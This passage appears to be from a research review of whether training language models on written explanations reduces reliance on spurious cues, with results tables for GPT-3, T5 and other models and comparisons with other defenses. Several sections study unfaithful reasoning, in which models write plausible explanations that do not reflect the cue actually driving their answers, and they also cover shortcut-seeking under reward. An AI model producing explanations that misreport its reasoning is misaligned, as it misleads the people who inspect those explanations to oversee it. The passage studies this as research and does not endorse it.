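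A model could fail on this claim in three ways. It could infer from the length that the claim is true, then write an explanation to fit, such as "This is true, the kidney is a vital organ." The length could instead lead it to write a falsehood that implies the label "true", such as "The kidney pumps blood around the body." Or the training explanations could contain their own cue, perhaps a phrase that people use mostly for true claims, and the model could learn to predict the label from that phrase.

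GPT-3 avoided all three on this claim. In a sample output that Ludan and colleagues print, it wrote that the heart is the organ central to circulating blood and answered "false". They don't say whether that model had been trained on data with a planted cue.

Let $x_1$ be an input with the cue and $x_0$ the same input without it. For an explanation-first model, the cue's effect on the probability of a label $y$ splits into two parts:

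$$p(y \mid x_1) - p(y \mid x_0) = \underbrace{\sum_e p(e \mid x_1)\,\bigl[p(y \mid x_1, e) - p(y \mid x_0, e)\bigr]}_{\text{around the explanation}} + \underbrace{\sum_e \bigl[p(e \mid x_1) - p(e \mid x_0)\bigr]\,p(y \mid x_0, e)}_{\text{through the explanation}}$$

The prediction-cue correlation combines the cue's direct effect on the label with any effect through the explanation, so the GPT-3 results don't show which effect explanation fine-tuning reduced. For the "@" sign, a researcher could separate the two by deleting the sign from a post, having the model explain both versions, and then having it label each version with each explanation.

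### Explanations that open with the verdict

Ludan and colleagues print five randomly selected explanations for CREAK, and two of them begin with the verdict. The one about the Brothers Grimm begins "This is true, they were German", and the one about Alan Greenspan begins "False". The other three give a fact about hearts, eyes or street art without the verdict, which appears only in the label.

An opening verdict defeats the purpose of putting the explanation first. If the explanation consists of a verdict $v$ and then a reason $r$, the probability of the output is

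$$p(v, r, y \mid x) = p(v \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, v)\; p(y \mid x, v, r).$$

The last factor is close to 1 because the label only repeats the verdict. On such examples, the model therefore makes its prediction in $p(v \mid x)$, before it writes any reason, as a label-first model does. A perfect cue can bring $-\log p(v \mid x)$ close to zero, just as in standard fine-tuning.

In SBIC, the formulaic explanations can reveal the label by the third word, as in "This post implies" and "This post does not imply". For CREAK, five samples are too few to estimate how often the verdict comes first.

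A model may also choose a label early without stating it. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model has to predict a label implicitly before it can explain one. They trained a T5 model to write e-SNLI explanations without showing it any labels, and a separate model then predicted the label from each explanation alone. Those predictions were right 89.11 percent of the time, compared with 90.52 percent when the explanations came from a model that had also learned to predict labels. The first model had evidently learned to choose a label, although nobody had trained it to give one. On commonsense questions with five options, where the explanations reveal less about the label, the figures were 45.45 and 53.15 percent.

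### The templates in e-SNLI

Explanations can reveal a label through their wording alone. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, found that the explanations in e-SNLI largely follow templates that differ by label:

| Label | Example of a template |
|---|---|
| Entailment | X implies Y |
| Neutral | Just because X, doesn't mean Y |
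| Contradiction | One cannot X and Y simultaneously |

*Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, reports a collection of 28 templates that recur in the crowd workers' explanations. The workers had not been told to use these templates, which are a by-product of the task. The templates remained after the earlier cleaning of the dataset, which targeted explanations that copied whole sentences.

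In such an explanation, the frame indicates the label, and the words that fill X and Y can be the same for every label. Camburu and colleagues turned "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" into "Eat implies sleep" just by changing the frame. Someone who has seen neither the premise nor the hypothesis can therefore guess "neutral" from "just because". This helps explain why Wiegreffe and colleagues could predict 97.67 percent of e-SNLI's labels from the human explanations alone. Adding the sentence pair raised accuracy only to 98.72 percent. The wording of e-SNLI's explanations is unusually revealing. On the five-option commonsense questions, a model that saw the explanation and the answer options reached 68.63 percent, and adding the question raised this to 80.84 percent.

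A model trained on e-SNLI could use a cue in the input to choose the frame, fill it with words from the two sentences, and then infer the label from the frame. Frames that open with "Just because" or "One cannot" commit the model to a label from the start. "X implies Y" commits it slightly later, after it has written X.

However, the templates can't defeat the defense, because GPT-3 gained more from explanations on e-SNLI than on any other dataset. A planted cue can determine which template an explanation uses, but not the words that fill it in.

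Camburu and colleagues also showed how readily a model writes a false explanation to go with a wrong label. They tested the recurrent network from the original e-SNLI work, which writes an explanation and then predicts the label from that explanation alone. For each explanation it wrote on the SNLI test set, they made contradictory versions by removing a "not" or switching the template. A second network generated hypotheses that might lead the first to write those versions, and they checked whether the first network's output matched a contradictory version exactly.

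One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis was that a guy is outside in the snow, the network generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. When the hypothesis was "The guy is outside", it predicted a contradiction and explained that snowboarding is not done outside. The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a manual check of 100, 82 percent of the proposed hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases.

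We can't tell from a contradiction whether the network described its decision inaccurately or made a bad decision. Either way, a fluent explanation that fits the label is weak evidence that the network got the label from the input's meaning. The network's explanations contained neither a negation nor a known template for only 2.6 percent of the test set, which the researchers had to skip, so the network had picked up the workers' habits thoroughly.

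### Early tests of the link between label and explanation

The noise and masking tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, which date from 2020 and 2021, found a close link between the labels and explanations of T5 models. In the noise test, the researchers measured the quality of an explanation by how much it helped another model predict the label:

$$\text{quality} = \text{accuracy}(\text{input and explanation}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{input alone}).$$

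On commonsense questions with three options, label accuracy fell most steeply between noise variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason at variances up to 15. At 20 it gave no valid answer and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger". If only the labels or only the explanations had broken down, the model could hardly have been producing both by the same process.

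For the masking test, the researchers had to find the input words that matter for each output. The importance of input token $i$ for the label is the size of the gradient of the label's score $\ell$ with respect to that token's vector $x_i$,

$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell \rVert_1,$$

and its importance for the explanation is the sum of the same quantity over the explanation's tokens. They masked the top 10, 20 or 30 percent of the tokens, and masking those that mattered for one output also damaged the other.

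Wiegreffe and colleagues present both properties as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A model that used the "@" sign to choose both its label and its explanation would pass both tests, because hiding the sign would disrupt both outputs.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman (2023) put a biasing feature into the prompt and examined the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, illustrate the finding with a prompt that says a famous professor favors option C. Models tend to follow such a hint whether or not it is right and justify the answer on other grounds. The order of the answer options can have a similar effect.

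This result established that a cue can determine what a model writes without appearing in the text. But the study tested prompted models that were given hints at test time. A model fine-tuned on human explanations learns its cue from the training data and might behave differently, so the study doesn't show how often an unstated cue determines the explanation after such fine-tuning.

### Learning to skip the written step

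Wang and colleagues studied how a model comes to ignore what it has just written. They trained small three-layer transformers from scratch on two million short calculations of the form

$$a \times b - c \;\rightarrow\; d - c \;\rightarrow\; o,$$

where $d$ should equal $a \times b$ and all arithmetic is modulo 97. For example, $2 \times 9 - 19$ leads to $18 - 19$ and then to 96. In some examples they corrupted the problem by replacing $a$ or $b$ with a random number. In some they corrupted the written step by replacing $d$. The final answer $o$ always remained the answer to the original problem.

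To find out what a trained model relied on, they replaced $d$ in the model's own written step and checked whether its answer changed. The answer should change if the model computes it from the step, but not if the model works directly from the problem.

With uncorrupted data, the models used the written step, although they could have reached the same loss by ignoring it. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since working from the step takes one operation and working from the problem takes two. When they corrupted 1 percent of the problems and 10 percent of the steps, the model at first used the step and answered about 90 percent of the test problems correctly. Later it switched to working from the problem and reached about 99 percent. During the switch, it spread its guesses almost evenly over all possible answers whenever the problem and the step disagreed. When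 the researchers instead corrupted 10 percent of the problems and 1 percent of the steps, the model kept using the step.

In these runs, the models came to rely on whichever source predicted the answer better. This suggests that explanation fine-tuning may not protect against a planted cue that is always right in training. Predicting labels from e-SNLI's human explanations alone gets 2 or 3 percent of them wrong, so a model can get a slightly lower loss by taking the label from the cue and ignoring its explanation. GPT-3 may have avoided this because it trained for only four passes over 1,000 examples, too few for such a small advantage to matter. This reasoning extends results on arithmetic to text, and nobody has tested it with longer training.

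Wang and colleagues also studied shortcuts, using problems such as $(a - b) \times c \rightarrow d \times c \rightarrow o$ modulo 38. They argue that when $c$ is 0, 2 or 19, the answer is likely to be 0, so a model can guess it without the intermediate step. They report that models skipped the step more often on such problems, but they present the results only as curves. In the main text, they describe the rate of unchanged answers as lower on these problems, which would mean less skipping. Their other measures and interpretation suggest that they meant "higher".

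But the measure has a problem of its own here. If $c = 0$, the answer is 0 whatever $d$ is, so replacing $d$ can't change the answer even for a model that always uses the written step. With $c = 19$, a random replacement leaves the correct answer unchanged half the time, and with $c = 2$ one time in 19. A model that never skipped a step would therefore keep its answer on

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{19}\right) \approx 52\%$$

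of the shortcut problems, compared with about 8 percent over all values of $c$. The two other measures are affected in the same way. Some of the reported difference, and perhaps all of it, is arithmetic. The results with corrupted steps are the better evidence that training can teach a model to bypass what it writes. They cover only next-token training, although reinforcement learning on shortcut-prone data can degrade written reasoning as well.

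### Shortcuts inside correct steps

Written steps can also supply a shortcut that isn't in the problem. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained six-layer transformers with about 10 million parameters to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10 by writing out every step. They planted six shortcuts, each of which matched the answer in training and appeared only in the steps.

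In one of them, the model first evaluates an inner expression with value $z$, raises it to the fourth power by squaring it twice, and adds a second number:

$$\text{answer} = z^4 + y \pmod{10}.$$

In training, the researchers always set $y = z - z^4$ modulo 10, so the answer was always $z$. For example, if $z = 3$, then $z^4 = 81$, which is 1 modulo 10, so $y$ is 2 and the answer is 3. A model can learn to add $y$ and $z^4$, or it can copy the 3 that it wrote a few steps earlier. In the test, $y$ was random. If $z$ is still 3 but $y$ is 5, the correct answer is 6, and a model that copies still answers 3.

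| Shortcut in the steps | Accuracy, shortcut intact | Accuracy, shortcut broken | Answers that follow the broken shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an inner expression | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| A hidden intermediate number | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Sum of the positions where a result is 0 | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
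| Odd or even position of the final answer | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

Each percentage comes from 300 test expressions. The models had clearly learned the shortcuts, since confusion alone would not produce the shortcut's answer 70 to 99 percent of the time. The last shortcut depends only on where the answer appears in the text, not on any number in the calculation.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for short rules. Several rules fit the training data, and a learner that picks the one with the shortest description will choose a shortcut $r$ over the intended rule $f^*$ whenever $|r| < |f^*|$. They compared these models with recursive ones, which solve each subproblem in a fresh context and pass on only the result, so the context for computing the final answer doesn't contain the shortcut. The recursive models scored between 86.0 and 99.7 percent after the shortcut stopped working.

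Every training step in this study was correct, so accurate human explanations would not by themselves prevent such a failure. The frames in e-SNLI could be a similar shortcut. Hiding part of the text could help there too. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues built a system that predicts the label from the explanation alone, so a cue can affect the label only through the explanation. This does not stop a cue from shaping the explanation or the frame from revealing the label.

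The study has no models trained on answers alone, so it can't show whether writing out steps made shortcut learning worse. The researchers also chose shortcuts that the recursive models could not access, so the comparison between the two kinds of model is one-sided.

### Right answers with invalid steps

Even without a planted shortcut, correct answers can come with invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* used synthetic school mathematics problems whose dependencies were known exactly, so a program could check whether each step used the right quantities and did the arithmetic correctly. The 124-million-parameter model had been trained only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations.

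| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Luck accounts for some of this. The arithmetic is modulo 23 and zeros are common, so always answering 0 would be right about 15 percent of the time. Of the 4,096 problems with 23 operations, roughly 2,470 had invalid solutions, and 750 of those led to the right answer. Guessing 0 would have produced about 370 right answers, which still leaves several hundred that the written steps don't justify.

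About half of the 750 invalid solutions contained no error that a reader could see without going back to the problem. These solutions had correct arithmetic, but nearly all of them used the wrong quantity in a step. An explanation of a text label is harder to check, because no program has a list of the facts the explanation should mention.

In the same study, a regularity in the training data influenced what the model wrote. Every training problem asked for the last quantity in the chain of calculations. When the researchers asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the model sometimes kept computing toward the old target. With 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unneeded steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, and from 1.3 to 9.6 percent in problems with more irrelevant information. Of the unneeded quantities the model computed, 89 to 97 percent were on the way to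 the old target, compared with 18 to 28 percent of all the unneeded quantities it could have computed.

The effect was small and did not make the answers worse. On the standard problems with 20 operations, accuracy was 84.5 percent for the original question and 86.9 percent for the new one. A cue can evidently influence the written steps without determining the answer, so traces of a cue in an explanation don't prove that the cue determined the label.

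### Whether the explanation has to be faithful

In a footnote, Ludan and colleagues say they don't claim that the human explanations faithfully describe how a model decides, and that they use them only as an additional training signal. If training on explanations makes a model less dependent on a cue, the method has worked, regardless of what the model writes at test time.

The reply holds when the benefit comes from changes to the model's weights. A label-first model can't use its explanation to choose the label, so an unfaithful explanation does no harm there. The odd-one-out agents of Lampinen and colleagues also learned which feature to use from explanations that never influenced their actions. In one experiment in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the researchers scrambled the first tenth of the sentences in every training solution, and the model learned to write solutions scrambled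 in the same way. None of its solutions passed the check, yet its accuracy was 98.5 percent on problems with 15 operations and 60.1 percent on those with 23, about the same as after training on clean solutions.

The reply is weaker for the explanation-first models that Ludan and colleagues trained. If such a model bases its label on its explanation, a cue that shapes the explanation also shapes the label. For the defense to work, the explanation's content has to be fairly independent of the cue, even if it doesn't accurately report the model's reasoning. The low correlations on e-SNLI suggest that GPT-3's explanations were mostly independent of the planted cues, but the result for the "@" sign shows that they weren't always.

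The reply also doesn't help a developer who wants to read the explanations to find out whether the defense worked. The model could write "This post does not imply anything offensive" whether it considered the post's meaning or only noticed that it had no "@" sign. To tell which, the developer has to test the model on examples where the cue misleads, which requires knowing the cue. If the cue is hidden, such as membership in an embedding cluster, the developer may have only the explanations to inspect, and the cue is unlikely to appear in them.

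## Alternatives to training on written explanations

Explanation fine-tuning needs explanations for the training data, and it lowers accuracy somewhat when the data contain no spurious cue. For cues that a developer can name, defenses that take less work have sometimes performed as well or better.

### Ten examples in the prompt

Ludan and colleagues tried one such defense on four GPT-3 Davinci models that had learned a planted cue when the team fine-tuned them on e-SNLI labels. Without training the models further, they put ten labeled examples in the prompt in which the cue had no link to the label. In a variant, each example also had an explanation before its label. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the correlation between predictions and the cue. The last column gives the main results for explanation fine-tuning.

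| Cue | No examples | Ten examples | Ten examples with explanations | Explanation fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 69.8, 0.467 | 78.4, 0.109 | 72.4, 0.148 | 76.2, 0.291 |
| Present tense | 76.0, 0.336 | 86.0, 0.039 | 83.6, 0.085 | 86.6, 0.055 |
| Plural noun | 69.0, 0.578 | 83.6, 0.219 | 78.6, 0.304 | 85.4, 0.221 |
| Embedding cluster | 70.6, 0.595 | 71.2, 0.532 | 62.8, 0.691 | 89.2, 0.147 |
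| Average | 71.4, 0.494 | 79.8, 0.225 | 74.4, 0.307 | 84.4, 0.179 |

When the spurious cue was length, tense or plural nouns, ten labeled examples and fine-tuning on 1,000 explanations both gave an average accuracy of 82.7 percent, and the examples left a lower correlation with the cue (0.122, compared with 0.189). When the cue was the embedding cluster, the hardest of the four to notice, the examples barely helped, and fine-tuning on explanations was 18 points more accurate.

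The ten examples can't have taught the models the task, because Davinci scored only 59.0 percent on e-SNLI without fine-tuning when its prompt included ten examples. The cue-trained models had evidently learned a lot about entailment that they weren't using.

Adding explanations made the prompt less effective for every cue. Fine-tuning had taught these models to answer immediately with a label, so they may have handled the new format badly. Even without fine-tuning, explanations in the prompt didn't reliably help davinci. They raised its accuracy on CREAK from 67.5 to 74.0 percent but lowered it on e-SNLI and SBIC.

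To choose examples that break a cue, a developer must know the cue or have data from a source without it. If the cue and label are unrelated, about half of the ten examples contradict the cue, so about five counterexamples were enough for the simple cues. Tu and colleagues trained models on additional tasks alongside the main one, without any explanations. Accuracy rose on challenging inference and paraphrase examples, while ordinary accuracy held steady. Most of the gain came from generalizing better from a few counterexamples, so this method can help little when the cue matches the label in every training example.

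### Explanations in the prompt

Later models made better use of explanations in prompts. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five models eight solved examples each, with or without explanations. They tested them on eight datasets built to mislead models, seven for inference (including HANS) and one for recognizing paraphrases. The explanations came from people, from GPT-3.5 after it had seen one human explanation per label, or from GPT-3.5 without any such model to follow. These averages also include two ordinary test sets:

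| Model | Labels only | Human explanations | GPT-3.5, guided by human ones | GPT-3.5, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 46.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 48.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Guided explanations helped every model. On the eight misleading sets alone, the average gain was about 6.5 points. Human explanations lowered the average for three of the five models. He and colleagues attribute this to the style of the human explanations, because models prompted with them mostly copied the input. One model generated, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her." The unguided explanations seem to have been too long. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for shorter ones, averaging 27 tokens, Mistral's average rose from 46.4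 to 56.2 percent.

For four of the five models, the largest gain from guided explanations came on PISP, a test set aimed at misleading patterns in the hypothesis. GPT-3.5's accuracy on it rose from 51.2 to 75.5 percent. This is better evidence that explanations help against natural cues than anything in the fine-tuning experiments of Ross and colleagues, although the effect depends on the model. GPT-3.5's gap between ordinary SNLI pairs and the misleading inference sets shrank from 10.5 to 5.6 points. Zephyr became more accurate on both, but its gap grew slightly, from 9.9 to 10.5 points.

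The relevance of the explanations mattered more in prompts than in fine-tuning. When He and colleagues swapped the explanations among the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, accuracy fell well below the level without explanations. When GPT-3 was fine-tuned on shuffled explanations, it had still kept about a quarter of the gain, possibly because irrelevant text helps only by changing a model's weights, which a prompt doesn't do.

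In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) had models explain every possible label before choosing one. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, right or wrong, for each of eight examples. The prompt included each example's explanations, followed by its correct label. Given a new input, the model wrote its own explanation for each label and picked the label with the most valid reasoning.

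In principle, this closes one route from a cue to the label. A model that writes a single explanation can use the cue to decide which label to argue for. A model that has to argue for all of them can't, although the cue can still sway its final choice. Honda and Oka used eight misleading test sets, most of them the same as before, and two ordinary ones. Each cell below gives the average for labels only, for one explanation and for an explanation of every label:

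| Model | Misleading sets | Ordinary sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3, 74.5, 77.2 | 87.3, 86.4, 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4, 74.3, 76.3 | 86.4, 84.0, 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7, 71.4, 75.3 | 84.1, 83.8, 82.8 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.3, 72.7, 74.8 | 83.3, 85.3, 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 58.9, 61.4, 62.0 | 66.9, 69.9, 70.1 |

Explaining every label gave all five models their best average on the misleading sets, but four of them lost accuracy on ordinary data, and Phi-4 lost 7.7 points. This pattern could appear if the models stopped using natural cues or if arguing for wrong labels interfered with their predictions. The study has no measure of reliance on cues that could distinguish these causes.

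Honda and Oka also tested whether GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, needed written explanations in its prompt. On ANLI, a three-part inference dataset written to fool models, it averaged 64.4 percent with labels only and 68.2 percent with one explanation per example. Labels plus a one-line instruction to think step by step gave 68.8 percent, so the instruction helped about as much as the explanations. Explaining every label raised the average to 70.9 percent, but only when the prompt included examples of such explanations. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to consider each label without showing it how, it often produced generic reasoning and averaged 68.5 percent.

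### Reasoning learned from rewards

Current models learn much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards correct answers, so nobody has to write explanations. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning learned this way resists shortcuts on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what characters in a story know, want or believe about each other's beliefs.

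Many such datasets have a simple flaw. In Hi-ToM, for example, a model can get about 95 percent of the questions right by always choosing the place where the object was when the outermost character in the question left the scene.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts, and then tested it on Hi-ToM:

| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
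|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised, answers only | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement, without reasoning | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All three methods made the model worse on the new dataset, Hi-ToM, than it was before training, and reasoning improved the score by only about a point. Hi-ToM also has a shortcut, so these scores don't measure reasoning alone. But they show that what the model learned from ExploreToM led it to wrong answers on Hi-ToM, whether or not it reasoned first.

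The reward explains why. Each output gets one point for using the required format and one for a correct final answer. For each question, the model writes several outputs with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and training makes an output more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

A correct output gets the same reward, and therefore the same advantage, whether the model worked out what each character saw or applied the shortcut. If the model is right 62 percent of the time when it works out what each character saw and 95 percent of the time when it applies the shortcut, the reward favors the shortcut. Standard fine-tuning has the same weakness.

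On data without known shortcuts, learning to reason helped. After training on the OpenToM dataset, the 7B model scored 89.1 percent with reasoning, compared with 78.7 after reinforcement learning without reasoning and 83.1 after supervised training on answers. The model trained with reasoning also transferred better to ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations, where it scored 70.4 percent, compared with 67.5 for the untrained model and 56.8 for the supervised model.

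Zhong and colleagues then made small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". On OpenToM, the supervised model lost 17.1 points and the reasoning model lost 7.9. This suggests that the reasoning model relied more on the words that determine the answer. But one model was trained on answers with supervision and the other was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, so either the training method or the reasoning could explain the difference. The study also did not include a model trained on written explanations.

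Changing the training method without adding reasoning is not a general defense either. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) from Scale AI compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from judgments of good and bad responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse response, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses responses marked individually as good or bad. The researchers trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10 or 90 percent of the examples had a spurious pattern. In one dataset, only the good answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date.

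Supervised training did better than the preference methods, DPO and KTO, on the document questions, often scoring about 40 to 48 percent while they scored 30 to 34. DPO and KTO did better on school mathematics. Raising the share of spurious examples from 10 to 90 percent often lowered accuracy, but in some settings it made little difference or raised accuracy.

The study measured only accuracy and had no training set entirely free of the patterns, so a method may have scored higher just because it suits the task. The largest drop is also hard to interpret because it came from data in which the good response was always "no answer". A model trained mostly on such data has learned to give wrong answers, not to follow a cue in the input.

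### Defenses aimed at the cue

If a developer knows that "@" signs are misleading a classifier, the obvious remedy is to delete them from every post before training. *Causality-aware post-training*, the method of Gui and Ji, extends this idea to cues that deletion can't remove. It targets associations between the events in a question and its answer, and works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three examples that people have annotated, finds the events in each training question and replaces them with placeholders. "Husbands set the alarm" might become "symbol 1 equals 1".
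2. A program replaces the placeholders with random capital letters, so no letter goes with any particular answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes a model on the rewritten questions, with or without reasoning steps before the answers.
4. At test time, every new question goes through the same replacement.

The developer needs to know that the cue is in the events and that the correct answer doesn't depend on what the events are, but not which event is misleading. The content doesn't affect the answer to a formal logic problem, but it does determine the label of an offensive post or a claim about Harry Potter, so replacing it there would remove what the label depends on.

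Gui and Ji also trained models on reasoning steps without replacing the events, so their study is the closest to a direct comparison with explanation fine-tuning. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 90 percent of two datasets of yes-or-no questions, PrOntoQA (deductive logic) and CLadder (cause and effect). The "anti-sense" tests swap or alter the events so that they go against common sense.

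| Training | PrOntoQA, ordinary | PrOntoQA, anti-sense | CLadder, ordinary | CLadder, anti-sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 100.00 | 58.00 | 90.29 | 86.54 |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 100.00 | 74.00 | 95.38 | 95.67 |
| Answers only, events replaced | 99.25 | 91.50 | 87.60 | 89.42 |
| Reasoning steps and answers, events replaced | 99.50 | 93.00 | 93.08 | 94.62 |

On PrOntoQA, training on reasoning steps raised anti-sense accuracy by 16 points, and replacing the events raised it by 33.5. After the events were replaced, training on reasoning steps added only 1.5 points. Removing the cue therefore raised accuracy about twice as much as training on explanations, in a case where the cue was strong and someone knew where to look for it.

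On CLadder, the steps helped more than the replacement did, raising accuracy by 9.1 points compared with 2.9. Models seem to rely little on familiar events in CLadder, so the replacement had less to fix. GPT-4o, without training, scored about 56 percent on both the ordinary and the anti-sense questions. The steps also raised ordinary accuracy by 5 points, so they probably helped because the problems are hard. In both datasets the steps are formal derivations, which are more reliable than crowd workers' remarks.

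Replacing the events can reduce ordinary accuracy substantially when there is little training data. Gui and Ji report a loss of no more than 3 percent, but their results with 100 training examples from PrOntoQA show a drop from 99.75 to 89.00 percent for answers alone and from 99.50 to 87.50 percent with reasoning steps.

*Counterfactual test-time augmentation* leaves the trained classifier as it is. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, assume that the user knows the cue and every value it can take. If the cue is the gender of the person in a biography, a second language model rewrites each biography as one about a man and one about a woman, changing nothing else. The classifier labels both versions, and the method averages its predictions:

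$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(x_s),$$

where $x_s$ is the input rewritten so that the cue has the value $s$, $M$ is the classifier's probability for label 1, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. With equal weights, the result no longer depends on the gender in the original text.

To see what remains, suppose the classifier has learned the training distribution exactly, and that the cue and the relevant content are independent for texts with the same label. The classifier's log-odds for label 1 are then

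$$\operatorname{logit} M(x_s) = z(x) + \log \frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)},$$

where $z(x)$ is the log-odds that the relevant content alone would justify. If one gender occurs with 95 percent of the examples of one label and 5 percent of the other, the cue shifts the log-odds by $\log 19 \approx 2.94$ in either direction. For a text whose content justifies a probability of 0.88, the classifier gives 0.99 for one gender and 0.28 for the other. The average is 0.64, which favors the right label but with too little confidence. Equal weights therefore rank texts correctly, while the probabilities themselves are off. Matton and colleagues also derive weights that correct this, based on how probable the model finds each rewritten text, and a procedure that chooses between the two kinds of weight without labeled data.

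They tested the method on six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. After fine-tuning the models with a cue of this strength, they reversed its link to the label in the test data. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random example of label 1 above a random example of label 0. Guessing gives 0.5. In one task, models had to tell attorneys from paralegals, and the cue was gender. Models fine-tuned on labels alone had an average AUROC of 0.378. Averaging over the rewritten biographies raised it to 0.945, the same as training on balanced data. In another task, models had to judge whether a mathematical solution was correct, and the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". The method raised the AUROC from 0.077 to 0.676, compared with 0.791 for balanced training.

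In theory, the method would fail with a perfect cue, because the shift in log-odds becomes infinite. The classifier then gives a probability of 1 for one version of a text and 0 for the other, so the average is 0.5 for every text. Matton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every value of the cue occurs with both labels. GPT-3 came close to this case with the "@" sign, so averaging its predictions with and without the sign might have recovered very little. Explanation fine-tuning, by contrast, gave its largest gains with perfect cues.

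An editor also has to be able to change the cue without changing what the text means. Adding or deleting an "@" sign is easy, but moving a text into a different embedding cluster would probably change its meaning and therefore its correct label.

Both of these defenses require someone to find the cue first. Zhong and colleagues partly automated this search. They asked a language model to propose simple rules for answering a dataset's questions. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 points on held-out examples. Together with a statistical check for features such as answer length, this method flagged four of eight theory-of-mind datasets. An audit like this can find rules that can be put into words, but it would probably miss an embedding cluster.

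### Costs of the defenses

None of these studies uses the same model and data to compare training on human free-text explanations with a defense aimed at the cue, so the table below compares the drawbacks of the defenses rather than how well they protect against spurious cues. The last column gives the change in accuracy on ordinary data relative to the same kind of model without the defense.

| Defense | Needed knowledge of the cue | Human input beyond labels | Extra text at test time | Ordinary accuracy |
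|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation fine-tuning (GPT-3 Davinci) | None | 10 to 1,000 explanations | One explanation | −1.75 points |
| Ten examples in the prompt | Enough to choose examples that break it | None | A longer prompt | Not measured |
| Explaining every label | None | One explanation per label | One explanation per label and a longer prompt | −7.7 to +3.2 points |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | None, but the data must be free of shortcuts | None | A chain of reasoning | +6.0 points on OpenToM |
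| Replacing events | That events carry it | Two or three annotated examples | A rewritten input | −12.0 to +10.4 points |
| Averaging over edited inputs | The cue and all its values | None | One edited input per value | Loses any help from the cue |

Adding explanations raised the cost of fine-tuning each Davinci model by only about $2. The main running cost comes from the text the model generates before each label. A label-first model avoids this cost, but the evidence that label-first training protects against cues is much weaker. Averaging over edited inputs requires no training, but every prediction requires a call to a second model and one classification per value of the cue. For a classifier that handles millions of posts, retraining once on data balanced with respect to the cue would probably cost less, and it usually worked at least as well in the fine-tuning tests by Matton and colleagues.
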